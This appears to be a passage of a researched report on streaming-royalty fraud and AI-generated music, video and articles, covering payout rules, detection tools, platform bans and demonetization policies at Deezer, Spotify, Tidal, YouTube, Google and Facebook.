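In 2023 Deezer announced a modified form of pro-rata, which it calls artist-centric. The system counts at most 1,000 plays a month from each user, so if a subscriber makes 2,000 plays, each counts as half, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer’s ‘artist-centric’ model now has a new ‘user-centric’ element*. Deezer's press release said that every user would count for 1,000 plays however many they made, which would have made the rule user-centric, but Music Business Worldwide concluded that it was capped pro-rata. It also asked whether 1,000 plays, about 33 a day, was too low for keen listeners. Deezer's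 chief executive at the time said that 1,000 plays captured more than 90% of a typical user's behavior and that anything above was "very prone to abuse", as quoted in RouteNote's *Deezer’s CEO reveals new dimension to royalty changes*. The French songwriters' society Sacem also adopted the system in January 2025, Complete Music Update (2025) reported.

Deezer's cap works like the one in ScaledUserProp, except that the number is fixed. If the average user makes 600 plays and artists get 65–70% of the money, a bot at the cap earns 8–17% more than an average fee. Without the cap, one of Smith's accounts would have earned more than 20 times the fee. The cap removes nearly all the profit, and the cost of running the account may cancel out the rest. On these figures, the cap would have to be below about 860 plays to be fraud-proof if artists get 70%.

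Other parts of Deezer's system may restore some of the profit from fake listeners. Deezer counts plays double for artists with more than 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 listeners, and gives another boost when listeners search for a song themselves. Smith's 1,040 accounts could have qualified 10,000 invented artists for the double count at once, with nearly 2,000 plays a month each. Software could also trigger the search boost by typing song titles into the search box.

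Spotify still divides royalties pro-rata, but since April 2024 a track has had to reach 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties, as Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* explains. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that nobody can aim for it. Tracks below 1,000 plays had earned an average of three cents a month, and that money now goes to eligible tracks. The rule does not apply to songwriting royalties.

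Spotify expects the threshold to discourage schemes that earn a little from each of many tracks. It would discourage small operators, but Smith's 2017 estimate comes to 241 million plays a year. If those plays had all been on one service, they could have brought 241,000 tracks up to the threshold, with up to 1,000 different accounts playing each one.

Yu argues that such a threshold can increase fraud. A threshold below the level cheaters already reach changes nothing, but if it is slightly higher, they buy more plays to qualify, which lowers the value of every play and leaves all artists worse off, including the cheaters. Yu did not model the requirement for different listeners and treated each track as a separate artist, so the argument has little bearing on an operator who must decide how many tracks to spread a fixed number of plays across.

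### Fines

Spotify also withholds royalties on plays it identifies as artificial and charges labels and distributors for each track with a very high share of such plays, according to Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*. The distributor FUGA lists the charge as €10 per track per month and deducts it from the client's next royalty payment. Another distributor, Random Sounds, puts the threshold for the charge at 90% artificial plays in a month (*What happens when Spotify fines a track for artificial streaming*).

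A charge per track is well suited to countering Smith's method. He spread his plays over 100,000 songs, so each song got about 200 plays a month, worth roughly a dollar. If Spotify had flagged one in ten of those songs each month, the fines would have canceled the income from all of them. Using more songs makes each one look less suspicious but raises the total fine if Spotify finds them.

The fine also gives distributors a reason to expel suspicious customers, since they may be unable to recover it from a customer who has emptied the account and disappeared. But musicians can be fined even if they never bought plays, for instance when a bot-driven playlist includes their song. The distributor TuneCore responds to this complaint on its help page by explaining that Spotify's fraud team decides which tracks to flag.

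Apple Music instead charges a percentage of the royalties that the fraudulent plays would have earned. In February 2026 it raised this penalty from 5–25% to 10–50%, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*. If the penalty comes on top of the lost royalties, an operator at the 50% rate makes nothing once Apple detects two-thirds of the plays, even if the accounts cost nothing to run. At the 10% rate, Apple would have to detect 91%. Apple refused to pay for two billion plays in 2025, worth about \$17 million, according to Ross (2026) in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*, but nobody outside the company can tell what fraction of the fraud this was.

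### What payout rules leave open

Generated songs that attract real listeners earn money under all of these rules, because fraud-proofness limits only what an operator can gain by adding fake subscribers. Someone who falls asleep to a generated piano piece is a genuine subscriber. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately left AI-generated music out of their model because services differ on whether to allow it. Deezer excludes rain sounds and white noise from royalties, but it does so based on content, which can't be judged by a formula that uses only plays.

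Fake plays can also raise a musician's chart position, so a musician may regard a loss of \$3.66 per account as cheap advertising. User-centric royalties don't address this unless the service also changes how it counts plays for its charts.

Fraud-proofness and bribery-proofness both compare the attacker's gain with a subscription fee, so neither guarantee covers hijacked accounts, for which the attacker pays no fee. If the owner makes 600 plays a month and the hijacker adds 600 more, the user-centric rule gives the hijacker half of that subscriber's royalties. On a \$10.99 subscription with *α* at two-thirds, that is \$3.66 a month, almost all of it profit. The rule still limits the hijacker's gain to \$7.33 a month per account.

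Free accounts have no fee to lose either. SoundCloud's rule divides advertising revenue as well as subscriptions, and payouts depend partly on how many advertisements a listener has heard, according to Mixdown. A bot that plays advertisements can therefore earn money for its operator's songs, while the operator pays only to run the account. Under user-centric division, this money comes from the bot's own advertisements, so the advertiser bears the loss instead of other artists. Ghosh and colleagues modeled only paying subscribers and left services with a free, advertising-funded tier to future work.

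## How Deezer and other music services filter AI-made songs

Royalty formulas use play counts, so royalties for an AI-generated song are calculated the same way as for any other. Since January 2025, Deezer has also used software that recognizes audio from generators such as Suno and Udio, which turn a short written prompt into a finished song. Other large services now have rules on AI music, but they disagree about what to do with the songs they identify.

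### Deezer's figures

At the start of 2025, fully AI-generated songs made up about 10% of the tracks Deezer received each day, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*. The article also gives the company's figures for April 2025 and April 2026. The September figures in the table come from Deezer (2025), the January figures from Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026), and the June figures from Deezer (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

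| Month | AI-made tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

AI-made deliveries more than quadrupled in 14 months, while the number of other tracks hardly changed, so generated songs have added to the usual supply. In the June row, 90,000 is a monthly average, but Deezer reported a share above half only for peak days. The share on an ordinary day in June was probably a little lower.

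*Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reported that 43% of the tracks delivered to Tidal, a smaller service, in the 90 days before late November 2026 were wholly AI-generated. This is similar to Deezer's proportion and supports its count, unless both companies use the same detection software.

AI-made songs get 1–3% of all plays on Deezer. Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalog. It pays no royalties on plays it considers fraudulent.

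Deezer's own policy affects both percentages. It keeps AI-made songs out of recommendations and editorial playlists, which reduces genuine listening but doesn't stop bots from playing them. Suppose AI-made songs get 85 bot plays and 15 genuine ones. If recommendations had added another 85 genuine plays, the fraudulent share would have been 46% instead of 85%, with the same number of bot plays.

Deezer considers it evident that people upload these tracks mainly for fraud. But the 85% is a share of plays, and most AI-made tracks may have no plays. On Tidal, 96% have none, so a small minority of tracks could account for all the fraud.

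Outsiders can't see the play records, so they can't check which plays Deezer counted as fraudulent or when the share reached 85%. If its fraud software treats a song's AI origin as grounds for suspicion, the 85% figure is partly circular. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject because it has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026. Billboard uses the detector to identify AI-made songs in its charts.

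### How the detector works

The software looks for artifacts that generators leave in the audio. People usually can't hear them, and they rarely occur in real recordings. Many generators create a compressed representation of the song and then expand it, in several steps, into a waveform with tens of thousands of values per second. This expansion is a common source of artifacts. Each step repeats the same small operation at regular intervals, which can leave faint, evenly spaced peaks in the sound's frequency spectrum. The positions of the peaks depend on the generator's design, not on the song. Deezer says the artifacts are distinctive enough for its software to tell which generator made a track.

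Deezer's detection tool has trouble with new generators. Its researchers spent two and a half years on the tool and acknowledged in a published report that it recognizes songs only from certain generators, so uploaders can get around it (Michigan Public, 2025). By July 2026, Deezer could extend the tool to almost any generator if it had examples of the output, and it reported progress on detecting songs from generators without examples.

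Deezer says the tool is 99.8% accurate, missing about two in every 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. The company did not give separate rates for unfamiliar generators, or for songs edited or re-encoded (saved again in another compressed format) before upload. Editing and re-encoding change the spectrum and could weaken the traces.

Deezer can measure its miss rate only on songs whose origin it already knows. At a miss rate of two in 1,000, its software would miss about 180 of 90,000 AI-made songs a day. If 5% of AI uploads came from a generator that the software could not recognize at all, it would miss nearly 5,000 a day, and Deezer's published counts would not show it.

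Human listeners are no substitute for detection software. In a survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer in November 2025, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one real one, and 97% could not tell them apart. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, the 3% who passed were fewer than the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin for each song. The law firm CMS cites this result as a difficulty for Bandcamp, an online music store that banned AI-generated music in January 2026 and appears to rely on user reports and manual review.

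### How many musicians the detector wrongly flags

If 90,000 human-made and 90,000 AI-made tracks arrive in a day, at a false-positive rate of 0.01% the software wrongly flags nine human-made tracks and correctly flags 89,820 AI-made ones, so about one flag in 10,000 is wrong. If only 100 AI-made tracks arrived that day, the software would still wrongly flag nine human-made tracks, but these would make up 8% of its flags.

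The large volume of AI music therefore makes each flag more likely to be correct, but it doesn't help the musicians whose tracks would still be wrongly flagged, at a rate of nine a day or about 3,300 a year. A service that scanned a back catalog of 100 million human-made songs would wrongly flag 10,000, but it could avoid most of these errors by exempting songs released before music generators existed.

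To reduce errors further, Deezer applies its AI tag to whole albums. How much this helps depends on how Deezer combines the results for individual tracks, which it did not explain. If one flagged track were enough to tag a ten-track album, the chance of wrongly tagging a human-made album would rise to about one in 1,000. If the software had to flag most of the album, random errors would almost never lead to a wrong tag. But errors may not be random, because songs on one album often share a producer, instruments and effects. An unusual sound that causes an error on one track could cause errors on all ten.

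### Labels, recommendations and royalties

If a service wrongly labels a song as AI-made, the mistake is embarrassing, but the service can correct it. If it wrongly excludes the song from recommendations, the musician may lose listeners who never come back, and may not notice. If it wrongly refuses to pay royalties, the musician loses money for plays that really happened. An error rate that is acceptable for labeling may therefore be too high for withholding royalties. The large services differ in which of these measures they use.

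| Service | Label | Recommendations | Royalties | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Fully AI music | Excludes it | Pays for genuine plays | If used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Spotify | Artists with AI-generated identities | Excludes these artists by default | Usual 1,000-play threshold | Spam, whether or not AI made it |
| Tidal | Fully AI music | Irrelevant after the ban | None | All fully AI music, from December 9, 2026 |
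| YouTube | Songs in which AI played a significant part | Shows less low-quality AI music | Advertising money only | No general ban |

Deezer announced its two grounds for removal in July 2026. An operator could easily get around the six-month rule by having bots play each song once. At 636 plays a day, one of Michael Smith's bot accounts could have played more than 115,000 songs in six months. Deezer could still remove the songs if it recognized those plays as fraudulent, which is the other ground for removal.

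BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules* quotes Spotify as having removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in 12 months. eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown* (2025) dates the announcement to September 25, 2025. The spam tactics listed in Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* include mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to rank higher in searches, and artificially short tracks. AI makes all of these easier, but anyone can do them with human recordings. The 75 million figure counts spam tracks, so it is not comparable with the 13.4 million AI-made tracks that Deezer tagged in 2025, although headlines and news stories have reported it as a count of AI tracks.

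In October 2026, Spotify gave the same figure of more than 75 million removals and said it had kept more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). Spotify did not specify the period for the removals (EconoTimes, 2026, *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations*). They may largely be the ones it had announced a year earlier.

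In September 2026, Spotify introduced an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose identity may be AI-generated, and by default Spotify leaves these artists out of recommendations. According to NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), the company looks at whether names, identities and images appear to come from generative AI, and the badge does not depend on how the artist made the music. So a real person who uploads only generated songs can avoid the badge. Musicians can disclose how they used AI in a song through a separate system of AI credits.

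Tidal went further by ending royalties for wholly AI-generated music on June 29, 2026, and setting July 15 as the start date for labeling it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. The uploads continued, and on November 6 more than 60% of deliveries were AI-generated, probably because distributors send a song to many services at once, so an uploader saves nothing by leaving out the one that doesn't pay.

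On November 24, Tidal announced that it would reject and remove all such music from December 9. Its music lead, Robert Andersen, said that labeling the songs and withholding royalties had not been enough. Giella reports that he expected to delete 29 million songs, while *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) gives roughly 27 million. If 96% of the 29 million have no plays, only about 1.2 million have ever been played. The banned songs already earned nothing on Tidal, so the ban mainly reduces catalog clutter and impersonation. Tidal had already taken down more than 65,000 tracks suspected of using another artist's name.

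YouTube chose a narrower rule, announcing on December 4 that it was excluding fully AI tracks from subscription payouts (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). They can still earn advertising money. YouTube identifies them with its own technology, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks, which are hidden signals that some generators add to their output (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*).

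Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told the *Financial Times* that cheap AI tracks were taking money from human artists. He said the financial effect was not yet significant and would not say how much AI music YouTube has. The rule, which music executives had lobbied for over months, looks like a precaution against a larger loss later. In *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026), Diab says YouTube is reluctant to ban whole categories because it grew out of videos uploaded by users. YouTube's parent company, Google, also has its own music generator, Lyria.

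### AI-made songs and fake listeners

To stop fraud, a service needs to know whether a listener is real, and a song's origin is only indirect evidence of that. On Deezer, about 80 of every 1,000 plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI-made songs received 10 to 30 of every 1,000 plays, at most 26 of the plays they received were fraudulent. At least two-thirds of the fraudulent plays therefore went to songs that Deezer had not identified as AI-made. A service that refused to pay for AI music but stopped looking for bots would still pay for most of the fraud.

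AI origin is still a useful warning sign of fraud. By the same figures, 6–7% of plays of other songs were fraudulent, so a play of an AI-made song was up to 12 to 15 times as likely to be fraudulent.

Labeling AI-made songs and excluding them from recommendations don't reduce a bot operator's revenue, because bots can play songs that aren't recommended. Refusing to pay for those songs can reduce it sharply. If Smith had uploaded 100,000 generated songs to a service whose detector missed two in 1,000, only 200 would have earned anything. His 661,440 daily plays would have come to about 3,300 for each of those songs, and he already knew that songs with too many plays got taken down. He would have had to buy or steal human recordings, or find a generator that the detector didn't recognize. Either would probably have cost him more than the dollar or two he was paying per song.

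A fraud filter lets through any AI-made song that real people choose to play. Whether subscribers' money should go to such songs is a separate dispute about whom streaming should support. YouTube has taken a position by withholding subscription money from fully AI songs, even if every listener is genuine.

### Songs made partly with AI

Many musicians use AI for only part of a song. CMS notes that automated tools for correcting pitch, stretching time and isolating vocals are already everywhere in music production. In 2026, an Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums reached number two on a chart of Australian singles. By August, it had been in the top 20 for 16 weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Australia's official charts would bar wholly AI-generated tracks but keep some AI-assisted ones.

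Detectors that look for traces in the audio are poorly suited to drawing this line, because they can't measure how much a person contributed. If someone spent a month writing lyrics and had Suno perform them, the whole recording would carry the generator's traces. If a band recorded a song written by a language model, the detector would have no traces to find. Copyright law has a similar difficulty. It generally requires some human involvement, but how much is far from settled, according to CMS.

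Musicians also object to software deciding who gets paid. In *Tidal AI policy*, a discussion on a guitar-learning forum, one user expected Tidal to offer an appeals process that would not favor the affected artists. At Deezer's stated error rate, few human-made songs would need an appeal, but that rate does not cover partly AI-made songs, and people may not agree on how to classify those.

The services reply that their rules spare musicians who use AI as an aid. Tidal's ban exempts AI-assisted tracks, and Diab told Flynn that musicians should not lose revenue or recommendations for using Lyria or a similar product. But the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated music may move. Along with ending payments for wholly AI-generated music, Tidal planned in June to extend its AI label to "substantially" AI-generated songs, according to Mixdown's *Tidal will stop paying royalties on 100% AI-generated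 music from July 15* (2026). A song with generated vocals and drums could well fall into that category.

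## AI-made videos and articles that earn advertising money

Many AI-made videos have a real audience, whereas AI-made songs often rely on bots for their plays. The operator uploads videos or articles, a search engine or a recommender (software that chooses what each person sees) shows some of them to people, and advertisers pay for the views. This business doesn't need fake views, so the revenue term *r* in the break-even condition depends on what people watch, and catching bots doesn't lower it.

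### Many cheap trials

A recommender can't reliably predict whether people will like a new video, so it typically shows the video to a small audience first, then to many more people if the first viewers click, keep watching or react. This lets uploaders test what viewers like for free. Anyone who can make videos cheaply can upload hundreds, see which ones the recommender promotes, and make more like those.

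Suppose one video in 200 gets a million views, worth \$2,000, and the others earn nothing. The average video then earns \$10. A video that costs \$100 to make loses \$90 on average, while one that costs \$1 earns a \$9 profit. Someone who can afford only ten videos has a 5% chance of a hit, but someone who makes 1,000 is almost certain to get at least one. If copying a hit raises the odds to one in 100, average earnings double to \$20 per video.

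*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that the recommender estimates interest from behavior, including likes and shares. Even a hostile reaction can therefore help a video. NPR (2025) interviewed Garilao, a maker of AI videos whose channel had nearly 600,000 subscribers. When people accuse him of producing AI slop (a common name for low-quality generated content), he gives the comment a heart and thanks them for engaging.

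The publication Indicator found 26 YouTube channels that used AI-generated material and false claims to profit from the trial of the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. Their videos, about 900 in total, drew nearly 70 million views in a year, or roughly 78,000 per video. At least one channel had switched to the trial from another subject.

Operators also reuse material across channels. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic hosts, duplicated videos and synchronized posting. The channels imitated news reports and sometimes included invented events. The network had close to two million subscribers and about 1,000 views per subscriber, which suggests that recommendations and searches brought in much of the audience.

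### Kapwing's study of YouTube

The most widely quoted figures on this business come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software and AI video tools. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025), published in the *Guardian*, reported that Kapwing surveyed 15,000 leading YouTube channels and found 278 that contained only AI slop. Those channels had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and earned an estimated \$117 million a year.

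For Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, researchers took the 100 top trending channels in every country from the tracking site Playboard and picked out the AI slop channels by hand. They then looked up each channel's views, subscribers and estimated revenue on Social Blade, another tracking site. In the data, which are from October 2025, Pakistan had 20 such channels in its top 100, South Korea had 11 and the United States had nine. South Korea's 11 had the most views, at 8.45 billion.

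The 278 channels are 1.9% of the sample, but that share can't be used to estimate how much of YouTube is AI-made. Kapwing chose channels that were already popular, which left out all the failed attempts and the operators who spread their output over many small channels. It also left out channels that mix AI slop with other videos. "Slop" is a judgment about quality, so another team might have counted differently.

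Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) in its feed. Of these, 104, or 21%, were AI-generated. Kapwing classed 165, or 33%, as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often but not always made with AI. The two groups probably overlap, because Kapwing writes in its summary that 21–33% of the feed may be slop or brainrot. Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* treats them as separate, which would bring the total to 54%.

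The test used one account on one occasion. A feed also adapts to what its user watches, so the result could depend on how long the researcher stayed on each video. Still, the test shows that YouTube recommended a lot of AI-made video to a user it had almost no information about.

The revenue figure is the weakest part of the study, because only YouTube and the channels can see what the channels earn. Social Blade multiplies a channel's views by an assumed range of rates, from 25 cents to \$4 per 1,000 views, and Kapwing used the midpoint. Kapwing estimated that the most-viewed channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, which posts videos of a realistic monkey in human situations, earned \$4.25 million a year. Using Social Blade's full range, the \$117 million total could be anywhere from \$14 million to \$220 million.

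The true figure is probably toward the lower end. Shorts generally earn much less per view than long videos, advertisers pay less to reach viewers in India or Pakistan than in the United States, and some of the channels may not carry advertising. At Kapwing's midpoint rate, Garilao's nearly 500 million views would be worth about \$1 million. According to NPR, he earned \$9,000 in one month, and at that pace he would need more than nine years to earn \$1 million. Unless his other months were far better, his real rate was well below Kapwing's.

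### What YouTube removed

In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content with the systems the company already used against spam and clickbait. Later that month, Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos. Those 16 channels had 4.72 billion views, 35 million subscribers and estimated earnings of \$9.8 million a year, according to Net Influencer.

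Many news stories said that YouTube had terminated all 16 channels. ARY News' *YouTube deletes viral 'AI slop' channels with millions of subscribers* reported that YouTube confirmed removing only 11, for breaking its rules on spam, scams and deceptive practices. Of the other five, one had lost its right to earn money and the owners had changed or deleted the other four, according to Roth's *YouTube's top AI slop channels are disappearing*.

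Eleven removals out of 100 channels in about three months works out to a daily removal rate, *h*, of roughly 0.13%, at which a channel lasts more than two years on average. The rate is close to TikTok's for the accounts in the NATO centre's test. Kapwing had just publicized these channels, so the rate for less conspicuous ones may be lower.

Other removals coincided with outside attention. YouTube suspended most of the AI-generated channels covered in DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) while the investigation was still under way. *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026) reported that in September 2026 YouTube acted against accounts that the news site Semafor had named earlier the same week. Investigators can examine only a tiny part of a site that receives over 20 million uploads a day.

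The business continued after the January removals. *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (Tubefilter, 2026) found several AI slop channels in Tubefilter's latest ranking of the world's 50 most-viewed channels. *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August, AI "news" channels were still drawing huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-voting states.

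### What YouTube refuses to pay for

YouTube more often leaves videos online and stops paying for them. Creators earn advertising money through its Partner Program, which has long excluded repetitive content. In July 2025 YouTube renamed this rule "inauthentic content", and in July 2026 it divided the rule into three categories, which Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) sets out:

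- Generic or repetitive content, such as videos that put the same characters in the same situation again and again with the same outcome.
- Unsatisfying or off-putting content, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress, or a realistic video of a celebrity death that never happened.
- AI personas on sensitive topics, such as an AI "doctor" who gives health advice.

YouTube changed its published test for which channels can earn money, although Matt Halprin, who runs trust and safety there, said that the underlying policy had not changed. The earlier page allowed a channel to earn money if an average viewer could clearly tell that its videos differed from one another. The page in force in August 2026 also expects each video to "deliver creative, educational, or other value". An operator can meet the first requirement by having a language model vary the plots. The second is harder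 to meet automatically, but also harder for a reviewer to apply consistently.

Only the third category depends on whether AI made the video. Halprin said the policy applies whether a creator used AI, computer graphics or neither. YouTube's music rule of December 2026, however, does depend on a track's origin. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) also covers that rule.

According to YouTube, reviewers judge whole channels but can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on the main theme, the newest videos and the most-viewed ones. Checking the most-viewed videos makes sense when producers make many cheap videos and a few hits earn nearly all the money. YouTube can also withhold earnings from videos that broke the rules and recover money it has not yet paid out. A channel can still profit if it stays eligible until the earnings from its hits have been paid out.

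Losing eligibility reduces *r*, but not always to zero. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (2026) notes that ineligible videos can stay on YouTube if they follow its general rules. A channel can still earn from the traffic in other ways. The South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom, whose videos of cute pets defeating wild animals had 2.02 billion views, appeared to link to an online shop that pays for referrals.

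The set-up cost, *c*, is higher for a YouTube channel than for a bot account. To share in advertising revenue, a new channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. An operator who loses a channel therefore has to build an audience again before earning advertising revenue.

### Hired faces and viewer surveys

YouTube automatically labels AI-generated video, and some channel operators have responded by hiring people to appear on camera. The Next Web reported on "ghost creators", who read AI-written scripts for news-style channels. One listing offered \$26 per script, with delivery within 24 hours. Synthetic-video detectors don't flag these videos because the presenter is real.

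Whether detection has made the business unprofitable then depends on how much each view earns. The Combs trial videos averaged 78,000 views. At Kapwing's midpoint rate, a video with that many views earns about \$160, enough to cover a \$26 actor. At the lowest rate in Social Blade's range, it earns about \$19, less than the actor costs.

YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate on a five-point scale whether a video seems like AI slop. The ratings could give the recommender information that clicks and viewing time can't. But *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports doubts about whether viewers can judge accurately, and concerns that Google will use the answers to train its own video generators. If viewers are poor at recognizing AI, the survey may partly measure whether a video looks poorly made, which would count against human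 beginners too.

### Creators who never show their faces

Since long before AI video existed, many people have made videos without appearing in them, using narration over maps, drawings or archive footage. According to Constantin, these creators complain that YouTube's recommender now favors hosts who appear on camera, so videos made entirely by humans lose viewers because they resemble AI slop.

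Creators who don't show their faces have some reason to worry about YouTube's policy on reused content. It lets YouTube stop paying an entire channel if reviewers "cannot clearly tell that you made the content". Its examples of acceptable videos include ones that mainly feature the person who uploaded them. Showing a face is therefore useful evidence of authorship, even though no rule requires it. But an operator can buy that evidence for \$26, and an honest creator may have good reasons for staying anonymous.

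Halprin replied that the rules concern how original a channel is, whatever tools its owner used. He also said that the number of flags a video receives doesn't affect whether the channel can earn money, which protects creators from rivals who organize mass complaints. A creator who loses eligibility has 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days. This addresses the complaint about pay better than the complaint about recommendations, because a creator whose videos appear in fewer feeds has no decision to appeal.

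Appeals can also fail. A creator called SplashPlate lost his channel in late 2025, and YouTube's support team told him several times that the decision was final. On December 10, after the case drew wide attention, YouTube restored the channel and acknowledged that the channel had not broken the rules, PPC Land reported. YouTube had said a month earlier that people review appeals, but other creators reported rejections that looked automated. SplashPlate said that hundreds of people were losing channels every day through similar errors, but YouTube has published no error rate to compare with his figure.

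### Articles in Google's results

Website owners can run the same kind of trials with articles and sell advertising space beside them. Since March 2024, Google's spam policy has forbidden "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping readers. The previous rule concentrated on automatic generation. The new one also covers pages written by people, and a site with 10,000 AI-written pages can comply if they are useful. Google can rank offending pages lower or leave them out of its results, which removes their search traffic and most of their *r*.

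In October 2025, the marketing firm Graphite published an analysis of 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graphite found that AI-written articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024, and that the two had stayed at roughly half each since then. In a companion study of articles that appeared in Google's results, only 14% were AI-written, and these tended to rank lower than human-written ones.

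Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles as AI-generated. Correcting for this error lowers the estimated AI share of published articles only from 50% to about 48%, but it lowers the share in search results from 14% to about 10%, if the detector was equally accurate in both studies. The AI share of the articles people read is probably lower still, because most clicks go to the first few results.

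Google Discover, a feed of articles on phones, recommends pages to people who have not searched for anything, much as YouTube recommends videos. By February 2025 the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found more than 1,000 AI-written news sites in French, some of which had appeared in Discover. His count does not show what share of the feed such sites make up.

| Service | AI share of what is published | AI share of what reaches people |
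|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 44% of deliveries in April 2026 | 1–3% of plays |
| Web articles | About half | 14% of articles in Google's results |
| YouTube | Unknown | 21% of the first 500 Shorts on one new account |

The last column mixes plays, search results and recommendations, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, on Deezer and in Google's results, AI-made material has a much smaller share of the audience than of the supply. Deezer doesn't recommend AI-made songs, and Google relies heavily on links and reputation, which new sites lack. Short-video feeds give unknown uploaders a better chance because they test each video on viewers.

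### Facebook's bonus payments

Facebook's performance bonus paid selected creators according to the engagement their posts received, including posts that were only a picture. In 2024 the journalist Jason Koebler traced many of the strange AI-generated images on Facebook to people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines, who were earning these bonuses and learning the methods from online tutorials. Even a small bonus was worth pursuing because wages there were low and a picture cost almost nothing to make.

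In July 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced penalties for accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's text, photos or videos. Facebook bars these accounts from its payment programs for a time and shows all their posts to fewer people. Meta also said that in the first half of 2025 it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement.

These measures make copying less profitable, but a newly generated picture isn't a copy of anyone's post. A page that generates 50 variations on its own successful picture can avoid the penalty for reuse, although YouTube's rule against repetitive content would cover this practice. Meta has mostly fitted AI into its existing rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists Facebook and Instagram among eight platforms that apply the same terms to AI-generated posts as to other user content.

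TikTok's creator program requires more than 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested*. A threshold like this suits an operator who uploads many cheap videos, because one popular video can be enough to meet it.

### When people choose to watch

If people enjoy an AI-made video about a monkey, it is hard to say whom its maker has exploited. The views are real, and advertisers reach real people instead of paying for bots. In his January letter, quoted in Boing Boing's *YouTube cracks down on AI slop* (2026), Mohan notes that watching other people play video games once seemed odd and is now mainstream. A platform that removed whatever its staff thought worthless might have removed those videos too. Cheap, formulaic entertainment also existed long before AI.

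This defense fails when the video deceives its viewers. Indicator found 24 channels with more than 1.7 billion views that mainly posted AI-generated legal, courtroom or police videos. In a similar case, two channels showed a synthetic version of the former US special counsel Jack Smith reading invented warnings of legal trouble for Donald Trump and his allies. People who click on such a video to hear from Smith are real viewers, but the operator obtained their views by fraud.

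Even harmless AI-made videos can reduce what other creators earn. YouTube pays the creator of a long video a share of the revenue from the advertisements shown with it. For Shorts, it pools advertising money and divides the creators' part by share of views in each country, much like the pro-rata rule in music. A popular AI-made Short therefore reduces what every other view earns, unless it brings in more advertising. It also takes up a place in the feed, as any successful competitor does.

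Advertisers also object to slop, because they don't want their brands to appear beside it. Tubefilter reports that some threatened in 2025 to take their money elsewhere, and Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering* reports that marketers welcomed that year's rule change. This gives YouTube a commercial reason to stop paying for such videos even when viewers like them. Refusing to pay is also milder than removing the videos, since people can still watch them.

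Cases are harder when viewing time is a poor guide to what people want. A writer for 404 Media described falling asleep to history videos on subjects such as medieval medicine, most of them more than three hours long. The videos were nominally what the writer wanted at bedtime. When awake, however, the writer quickly recognized them as AI-generated and concluded that they were drowning out the work of historians who spend weeks or months on research. If a recommender counts hours watched, sleeping through a three-hour video can register as strong interest in it.

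## Methbot, 3ve and fake audiences for advertisers

Between 2014 and 2018, the operators of two schemes called Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve") charged advertisers for showing ads that no person saw, mostly on counterfeit pages of well-known websites. The industry calls this invalid traffic, meaning ad views and clicks that do not come from a genuinely interested person.

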